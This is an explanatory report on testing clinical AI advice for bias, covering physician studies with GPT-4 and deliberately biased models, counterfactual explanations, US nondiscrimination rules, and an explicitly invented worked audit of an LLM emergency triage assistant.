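In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The patient had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a morning walk but now felt fine. The patient's father had had a heart attack in his early sixties. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw a white man, and the other half saw a Black woman reading the same script. Each physician answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. After each answer, they could consult GPT-4 and change their answer. For the first two questions they read a prepared response, and for the last two they could ask it anything.

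| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points in both groups, so the advice did not change the gap between them. The physicians were more accurate with the Black woman even before the advice, whereas an earlier study with the same case had found the opposite. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching.

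The result comes from one case and 25 physicians per group, which is too few to establish that both patients benefited equally. No group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. GPT-4 also had an unfair advantage, because its prompt described the abnormal heart tracing in words, while the physicians had to spot a subtle change in the image.

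More importantly, the experiment did not test whether physicians catch bias, because the prepared advice was good and was the same for both patients. A test of bias would need a model that recommended the emergency department for the man and a stress test in two or three days for the woman. Many physicians would probably have accepted that advice for the woman, since 62% had chosen the stress test before they saw any advice. Only 12% had chosen the emergency department, the correct answer.

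### Advice from a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians biased advice in an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen. For each patient, they estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause.

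The clinicians first judged two cases without a model. They then judged six with one, and in three of those the model's predictions were systematically biased (Axios, *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

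| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy from 73% baseline, no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The last figure comes from Jabbour and colleagues' *JAMA* article. The explanations may have helped slightly, but Suman Pal, an outside physician quoted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, notes that they did not significantly reduce the harm.

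Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as ordinary ones raised it. If those averages held in practice, a model without explanations would lower accuracy overall once its predictions were biased for more than about one patient in five (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)). This estimate is rough because the researchers deliberately made the biases strong.

The heatmaps showed evidence of the bias. For patients over 80, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and has no bearing on pneumonia. To recognise the bias, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap was highlighting bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was treating age as a disease. Many had no reason to look for this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants, whom it numbers at 572,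 did not know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

### Hiding the predictions that are likely to be wrong

A hospital that knows where its model is unreliable could withhold the advice for those cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses. They selected 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong. The errors were ordinary ones, with no bias built in. One group of clinicians saw these predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

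For those diagnoses, clinicians were right 66% of the time with no AI, 56% when they saw the wrong predictions and 64% when the model deferred. Hiding the predictions seems to have prevented most of the drop in accuracy, though each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. But clinicians made different mistakes when the model deferred, missing 18% more diagnoses and 35% more needed treatments than they did with no AI. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that there was little to find.

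Suppose an audit finds that a model is biased against older patients, and the hospital responds by hiding the model's predictions for anyone over 80. The patients the hospital meant to protect would then be the ones who miss treatments. Real software would also have to estimate which predictions to hide, whereas the researchers already knew the right answers.

### Reasons that make wrong advice convincing

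An LLM's written explanations can be harder for clinicians to resist than a heatmap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an LLM that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 correct answers changed to wrong ones.

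The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the LLM's answer. The table shows what they did when they had disagreed with the LLM and either they or the LLM had been right.

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, LLM wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

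Physicians were more likely to follow the LLM when a citation seemed to support its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to think the citation supported it.

None of this advice was designed to be biased, but biased advice can also come with good citations. In Wong's headache case, a model that kept a young woman out of the emergency room could have cited accurate statistics on how common idiopathic intracranial hypertension is in women her age. A physician who checked the source would have found support for the diagnosis and might not have asked whether the diagnosis justified the delay.

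Other experiments give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across the kinds of explanation they tested. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

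### Counterfactual explanations in front of clinicians

A counterfactual explanation ought to reduce over-reliance, the habit of accepting a model's advice when it is wrong, more than a heatmap or a list of important factors does. Heatmaps and lists give the clinician reasons to agree with the model, while a statement that the alert would have stayed off at a breathing rate of 20 encourages the clinician to ask whether that makes sense. A counterfactual explanation could also expose a bias directly by listing the patient's sex among the changes that would alter the output, but not if the software locks age and sex to keep its explanations practical.

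The most direct test is a small study by Lee and Chew, *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth. They rated each movement without the AI, then saw its rating and could revise their own. In one condition, a chart showed the three measurements that had most influenced the AI. In the other, the same chart came with text describing how those measurements would have to change for the AI's rating to change. Everyone completed eight ratings in each condition, and the AI was wrong in five of the eight.

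| Effect of adding counterfactual explanations | Therapists (56 ratings) | Laypeople (80 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 11 fewer | 28 fewer |
| Rejected correct advice | 6 more | 4 more |
| Wrong decisions overall | 5 fewer | 24 fewer |
| Average time per rating | 49 to 70 seconds | 63 to 80 seconds |

The overall improvement was clear for laypeople but not for therapists, who made five fewer errors, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Both groups still rated the movements less accurately after seeing wrong advice than before, though therapists' accuracy fell less with counterfactual explanations (2.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.6).

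The therapists' result also depends on how often the AI was wrong. In each condition, they saw wrong advice 35 times and correct advice 21 times. With counterfactual explanations, they accepted wrong advice 11 fewer times (a drop of 31 percentage points) and rejected correct advice 6 more times (a rise of 29 points). If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same shifts would prevent about three errors in every 100 ratings and cause about 26. This is not a forecast, because the numbers are tiny and therapists would probably trust a more accurate AI more. But the explanations seem to have made the therapists more sceptical in general, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

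Self-reported trust also fell, from an average of 74 out of 100 with the chart alone to 45 with the counterfactual text. Lee and Chew note that the lower figure is closer to the AI's accuracy in the experiment, 37.5%. Participants also found the counterfactual version less useful and more frustrating. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the idea that explanations make AI safe, cites a similar finding from another experiment, in which people shown wrong predictions did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. Clinicians' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which explanation is safest for patients.

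Researchers usually measure clinicians' preferences and self-reports. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger studies, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, with 39 nurses and physicians and a model that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians saw three kinds of explanation for each of five patients: a list of how much each measurement contributed, a counterfactual explanation, and a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, the risk is high".

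The clinicians rated how each explanation affected their trust in the model on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores meaning increased trust. They gave counterfactual explanations 0.37 and the list of contributions 0.54. After the experiment, they did not report that counterfactual explanations had significantly influenced which measurements they considered important. An expert clinician had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so the study could not show whether any of the explanations would have helped someone reject a false alarm.

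The experiment by Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), reported in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, included wrong advice. In it, 41 medical practitioners decided whether to approve prescriptions, given an AI recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation, including counterfactual ones. In *Clinical decision support*, a summary of the experiment, Lu warns that any of these kinds of explanation can lead to over-reliance.

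Other studies give mixed results. In one, 118 non-experts understood and trusted a model more with counterfactual images than with two kinds of explanation that highlight influential parts of an image. The review of medical imaging lists this study among the 8 (15.7%) with a low risk of bias. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that ordinary counterfactual explanations did not significantly change how much participants relied on the AI. Explanations that gave a range of values instead of a single one increased reliance, which is an improvement only if the advice is right.

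The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's advice and are distinct from the counterfactual explanations discussed here. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing them every time helped less, perhaps because users stopped reading them closely. Counterfactual explanations could also become less helpful if a hospital attached one to every alert.

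### Re-entering a case with one detail changed

A clinician who suspects a bias can try a small version of the paired test. With an LLM, they can enter the case in a fresh conversation, then again in another with one change, such as "man" for "woman". They should write down their own assessment first. Lee and Chew cite research in which deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, and a written assessment also makes it harder to drift towards the model's answer without noticing.

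The altered case belongs in a test copy, on a system that the hospital has approved for patient data. If it were entered in the live record, a colleague might act on the false detail. Many risk scores run automatically inside the records system and offer no safe way to test an altered case, so a clinician who suspects a problem can only report it.

A single comparison is weak evidence about whether a model is biased. Suppose an unbiased model sends patients with certain symptoms to the emergency department in 70% of runs, whatever their sex, while a biased one sends men in 90% of runs and women in 50%. A clinician enters the same case once as a man and once as a woman, and the model sends only the man. The biased model would give this result 45% of the time (0.90 × 0.50), and the unbiased one 21% of the time (0.70 × 0.30). A clinician who had put the chance of bias at 10% should now raise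 it only to about 19%. If the two answers had matched, the estimate should have fallen only to about 9%.

Goh and colleagues found this kind of variation by accident. During their study, GPT-4 consistently gave similar advice about the patient with chest pain, but when they repeated the same prompts in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. A physician who had changed the patient's race between two of those runs could easily have attributed the different advice to race.

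Running each version more times helps, but slowly. If the model sent the man in nine runs out of ten and the woman in five out of ten, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 14% of the time. With 20 runs of each version and the same proportions, that figure drops to about 1%. Few clinicians have time during a shift for 40 runs, plus runs of a paraphrase for comparison, and the result would still describe only one patient.

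The cause of a changed answer matters less when a clinician is treating an individual patient. Advice that changes with a medically irrelevant detail is too unstable to rely on, whether the cause is bias or chance, and they should decide without it. An unchanged answer is no reason to trust the advice, because the model could be wrong both times.

### What to record and when to report it

A report is most useful if somebody else can repeat the test from it. It should include:

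- the exact text of both versions, and the order in which the clinician ran them
- the model's name and version, any settings the clinician can see, and the date and time
- every full reply, including the ones that did not change
- the clinician's own assessment, written before seeing the advice
- any medical reason why the edited detail might matter

A model's full replies matter because bias can appear in its explanation even when its answer stays the same. Purkayastha and colleagues warn that a model told about a patient's background may add assumptions about, for example, how well the patient follows treatment or how much pain they feel. These assumptions could end up in the patient's notes and influence the next clinician.

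If following the advice could have seriously harmed someone, the clinician should report it at once through the hospital's usual safety-incident system, even if changing the patient's identity made no difference. An unexplained change in the advice after an identity edit is also worth reporting the first time it happens. The clinician doesn't need to prove bias first, since the people who maintain the model can run the hundreds of cases, repeats and rewordings that proof requires.

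An audit could start with a complaint that appears in several reports from clinicians, such as chest pain in women. The number of reports doesn't measure how common the problem is, because clinicians will mostly test cases that already look suspicious and are more likely to report a changed answer than an unchanged one. A lack of reports doesn't mean that the model is fair either, because a clinician who agrees with a biased recommendation has no reason to test it.

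## A hospital audit worked through, and the rules that call for it

Most American hospitals have a legal duty to look for discrimination in the tools that guide patient care. The duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the ban to decision-support tools in a 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210. The regulation doesn't require a counterfactual test, but such a test is one of the most direct ways to comply.

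### What the US rule requires

Since July 5, 2024, hospitals may not discriminate through their use of "patient care decision support tools". Since May 1, 2025, they must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

The rule covers hospitals, other health care providers and health insurers, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Another firm, DLA Piper (2024), notes that accepting Medicare payments is enough to bring a provider under it. The rule applies to tools that don't use AI, such as a triage flowchart on paper. It doesn't apply to software for scheduling, billing codes or staffing, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

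*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to hospitals from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives the fullest account of "reasonable efforts". A hospital could identify risks by reading published studies, keeping a register of its tools and asking vendors which inputs the tools use. It could reduce those risks by training staff, letting staff override a tool, investigating complaints and auditing the tool in real use. None of these steps is compulsory. The office judges each case separately, and it expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It also treats race as a more suspect input than age, which more often has a medical purpose.

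The letter comes close to recommending a counterfactual audit. It suggests that hospital policy could require staff to test whether a tool's output varies with its measurements of race, sex and the other characteristics, including before a new tool goes live. Its kidney example makes the same comparison for individual patients. A hospital that still uses the race-adjusted eGFR equation must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black don't lose referrals or transplant listings they would have got if recorded as non-Black.

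The letter also describes a bias that an audit would miss by changing only the patient's recorded race. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, can read too high in patients with darker skin. If a patient's true level is 90% and the device shows 94%, a triage model still receives the falsely reassuring 94% after the auditor changes the recorded race.

The duty to identify tools also covers only those that use at least one of six listed characteristics. Insurance, housing and the number of past visits are not on the list, though each changed triage decisions in earlier audits. A tool that used only those details might fall outside the duty, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

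### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down gender identity provisions in the 2024 rule. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those provisions, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. It is less certain how actively HHS will enforce 92.210. In spring 2025, the American College of Radiology said the department's intentions were less clear after a reorganisation and the removal of several compliance resources from its website.

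In July 2026, HHS also ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, an older civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. That liability had covered practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it does not repeal 92.210. It could still affect which evidence matters. HHS says it will consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination. A paired test that finds different advice for the same patient when only the stated race changes is more specific evidence than a statistical disparity. It doesn't prove that the hospital meant to discriminate, but a hospital that saw the result and changed nothing would be harder to defend.

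A third change will make it harder for hospitals to learn what is inside a tool. Since January 2025, federally certified records software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them the tool's training data, known risks, performance and maintenance plans. A rule finalised in October 2026 drops the requirement. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication and the rest on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Hospitals can still ask for the information, but vendors will no longer have to supply it to keep their certification. The civil rights office's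 letter suggests testing a tool's output when a vendor won't say what the inputs are, and more hospitals may now need to do so.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of the tools, whereas the civil rights office regulates how hospitals use them. The FDA was still gathering opinions on generative AI in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks", according to Reuter's *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (2026). The discussion paper doesn't require any tests. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk and requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and make the systems resilient to errors. Developers can choose which tests to use, and the Act doesn't require counterfactual ones.

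### Preparing the audit

The hospital in this example, its triage assistant and all the results are invented. The assistant is an LLM that reads a nurse's arrival note and suggests an ESI level. Several nurses have reported that it seems to underestimate the urgency of chest pain in women, and the hospital sets up a small team to investigate.

The team first sets up the assistant exactly as nurses use it, with the same model version, instructions, temperature and surrounding software. *Instability Floors* tested models without the guideline searches, safety filters or order checks that a hospital product may include, so its results don't describe any product. A prompt reworded for only one patient description spoiled the study's pilot, so if the hospital has to reword a request, it should reword every version and rerun them all. It should also log every failed or repeated request.

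The team then checks the assistant's accuracy on the hospital's own records, because a vendor's figures may not hold there. Panigutti and colleagues showed this with a model that lists a patient's likely next diagnoses. Its top ten suggestions included 64.3% of the true diagnoses in its developers' data, but 48.1% when the researchers retrained and tested it on records from a Boston hospital.

Next, the team chooses to compare whether the assistant assigns a patient to one of the top two levels, 1 or 2, because those patients go ahead of everyone else. The team also stores the full ESI level so that other changes aren't lost.

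Before anyone sees the results, emergency physicians and nurses list the edits and agree on what each should do.

| Edit to a chest pain case | Response the clinicians expect |
|---|---|
| "Man" becomes "woman", with pronouns to match | No change |
| "Came on suddenly" becomes "started suddenly" | No change |
| Two letters swapped in "pressure" | No change |
| "17 visits in the past 12 months" added | No less urgent |
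| Age changed from 34 to 74 | More urgent, or the same |
| Oxygen saturation changed from 97% to 88% | Level 1 or 2 |

The team leaves out complaints where sex is medically relevant, such as lower abdominal pain, because the first row would not hold for them. It also names the sex edit as its main test in advance, so it can't try several identity edits and report whichever looks worst.

The team draws 400 past chest pain cases at random, 200 from men and 200 from women, and writes a male and a female version of each. The equal split matters because software edits can leave a note slightly unnatural. If the model tended to rate unnatural notes as less urgent, this would lower the female version's rating in half the cases and the male version's in the other half, and the effects would roughly cancel.

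Choosing the number of cases requires a decent estimate of the instability floor. In *Instability Floors*, the first estimate, from only four cases, implied that 184 cases would be needed to produce 25 changed decisions, while the later estimate implied 289. The hospital's 400 cases, with a floor of about 9%, should produce around 36 changed decisions. The audit would then detect a true shift of 4 percentage points about 70% of the time, but a shift of 2 points less than 30% of the time.

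### Running the pairs

The team runs both versions of every case twice, in random order and in fresh conversations. It also runs a paraphrase of each original note.

| Comparison, 400 cases each | Decisions changed | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male version, first and second run | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| Female version, first and second run | 37 | 19 | 18 |
| Original note and paraphrase | 42 | 22 | 20 |
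| Male version and female version | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The two repeat-run rows give an average floor of 9%. The flip rate between the sexes is 10%, only one percentage point above the floor and slightly below the rate for a harmless paraphrase. An audit that reported only flip rates would probably have cleared the assistant.

The direction of the changes, unlike the flip rate, suggests that the patient's sex affected the decisions. When the audit changed the patient to a woman, 28 decisions moved towards lower urgency and 12 towards higher. If sex made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 1.7% of audits (two-sided exact p = 0.017). The net shift is 16 cases in 400, or 4 percentage points against women, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. The flip rate was unlikely to reveal this shift, because a uniform shift of 4 points adds less than one changed decision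 in 400 to the floor.

Four points is a large effect in a busy department. If 5,000 women a year arrive with chest pain, the assistant would put about 200 fewer of them in level 1 or 2 than if the same notes had described men. The interval corresponds to about 50 to 350 women.

The team also checks that the assistant responds to a dangerous vital sign. The assistant had placed 160 of the original cases at level 3 or below. When the team changes the oxygen saturation in those cases to 88%, the assistant moves 152 of them to level 1 or 2. The other eight are a safety problem whatever the patient's sex, so the team reports them to the vendor without waiting for the rest of the audit.

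### Reviewing the changed cases

The paired test shows that the assistant treats the two sexes differently, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Two emergency physicians therefore review the 40 changed cases, mixed with 40 unchanged ones. They choose a level for each case without seeing the patient's sex or the assistant's answers.

In 21 of the 28 cases where the woman was rated less urgent, the physicians choose level 1 or 2, so the assistant under-triaged her. In the other seven, they choose a less urgent level, so it over-triaged the man. In eight of the 12 cases where the man was rated less urgent, they choose level 1 or 2. The label alone therefore caused the assistant to under-triage 21 women and eight men. Over-triage of men explains only part of the difference.

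Including unchanged cases keeps the physicians from assuming that every case is suspect. It also reveals mistakes that a label swap can't. In five of the 40, the physicians choose level 1 or 2, but the assistant had given both versions a less urgent level.

The hospital now has evidence of a risk, and under Section 1557 it must make reasonable efforts to reduce it. It could stop using the assistant for chest pain, have nurses choose a level before they see the suggestion, or remove the patient's sex from the note before the assistant reads it. Removing the patient's sex is worth testing first, because it eliminated DeepSeek's bias against women in *EQUITRIAGE*, while telling the model to ignore demographics barely helped. But the hospital would need an exception for complaints where sex is medically relevant, and a note can still reveal a patient's sex through details such as a past hysterectomy.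 The hospital should test any fix on new cases, because one tuned to the original 400 may work only on them.

### Testing again after updates

An audit's results describe the assistant as it was on the days the team tested it. *Instability Floors* warns that companies update hosted models without changing the name customers see, and recommends repeating the measurements whenever the system may have changed. In one of its tests, 400 requests to a single hosted model returned 48 different system fingerprints, which are codes identifying the set-up that produced each answer. The regulation sets no timetable for reassessing a tool, and McDermott notes that the civil rights office describes the duty as ongoing without saying how often hospitals must do it.

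The hospital can detect many unannounced changes cheaply by rerunning the 400 original notes each month and comparing the answers with the stored ones. With a floor of 9%, it should expect about 36 differences. If it found 56, the assistant would almost certainly have changed, because chance alone would produce that many less than once in a thousand months. The flip rate is the right measure here because the team first wants to know whether anything has changed, before asking in which direction. The team should also check the total number of patients at level 1 or 2, because an update can make a model both steadier and more biased.

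The hospital should run the full audit whenever the model, prompt or reasoning setting changes. Its contract should require the vendor to announce these changes in advance, particularly once federal certification no longer requires vendors to describe how they maintain a tool.

### Staff time and data

The example needs about 2,400 model answers, including those for the paraphrases and the oxygen edits, which would cost $240 at ten cents each. The clinicians' time would cost more. If two physicians each spend three minutes on each of the 80 review cases, that takes eight hours in total, and checking the 400 edited pairs at a minute each takes almost seven more. Preparing the list of edits, extracting the notes and analysing the results would take additional time.

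*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit at Stanford of two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year. Doctors use these estimates to decide who should have a conversation about end-of-life care. One model came from Epic, which makes Stanford's records software, and the other from Stanford itself. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. It compared groups of patients without editing any inputs, so a counterfactual audit would divide its time differently but would face many of the same obstacles.

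Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one or two years, and sent chocolates with the requests. In primary care, 70 of 79 clinicians replied, and in hospital medicine 18 of 22 did. *Instability Floors* had less success, with only one clinician, a geriatrician, reviewing its four draft ranges of acceptable answers. Two of those ranges were outside her specialty.

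Missing data also limited the audit. Two cancer doctors at Stanford supplied 225 judgements, but after matching them to patient records and predictions, the researchers could use only 150 for Epic's model and 114 for Stanford's. They could not retrieve Epic's past daily scores, so they used a single day's scores for each department. The doctors could also see the Stanford model's alerts while making their judgements, which may have made that model look better than it was. Staff who responded to a survey most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers to routine audits of this kind. A hospital that plans to audit a tool should therefore save its inputs and outputs from the first day of use.

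The Stanford audit also found a gap between groups that a race swap would have missed. Among cancer patients whom the doctors considered likely to die within a year, Epic's model flagged 28 of 105. Among Hispanic or Latino men with their race recorded as "Other", it flagged none of 13. Race was not an input to the model, so there was no race field to edit. The gap must have come from other information in the records or from chance, and 13 patients are too few to tell which. A hospital needs group comparisons as well as paired tests, and enough records from its smaller patient groups to make the comparisons informative.

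All 10 decision-makers whom Lu and colleagues surveyed said the models' performance, overall and by subgroup, would affect whether they used them. Many hospitals could not produce such results with their own staff. *Instability Floors* points out that patients on Medicaid and those with limited English are concentrated at the hospitals least able to afford repeated testing. The federal rule reflects this inequality by requiring less of providers with fewer resources. A vendor or a group of hospitals could share the work of writing cases and edits, but each hospital would still have to run them on its own version of the tool, with its own prompt and settings.
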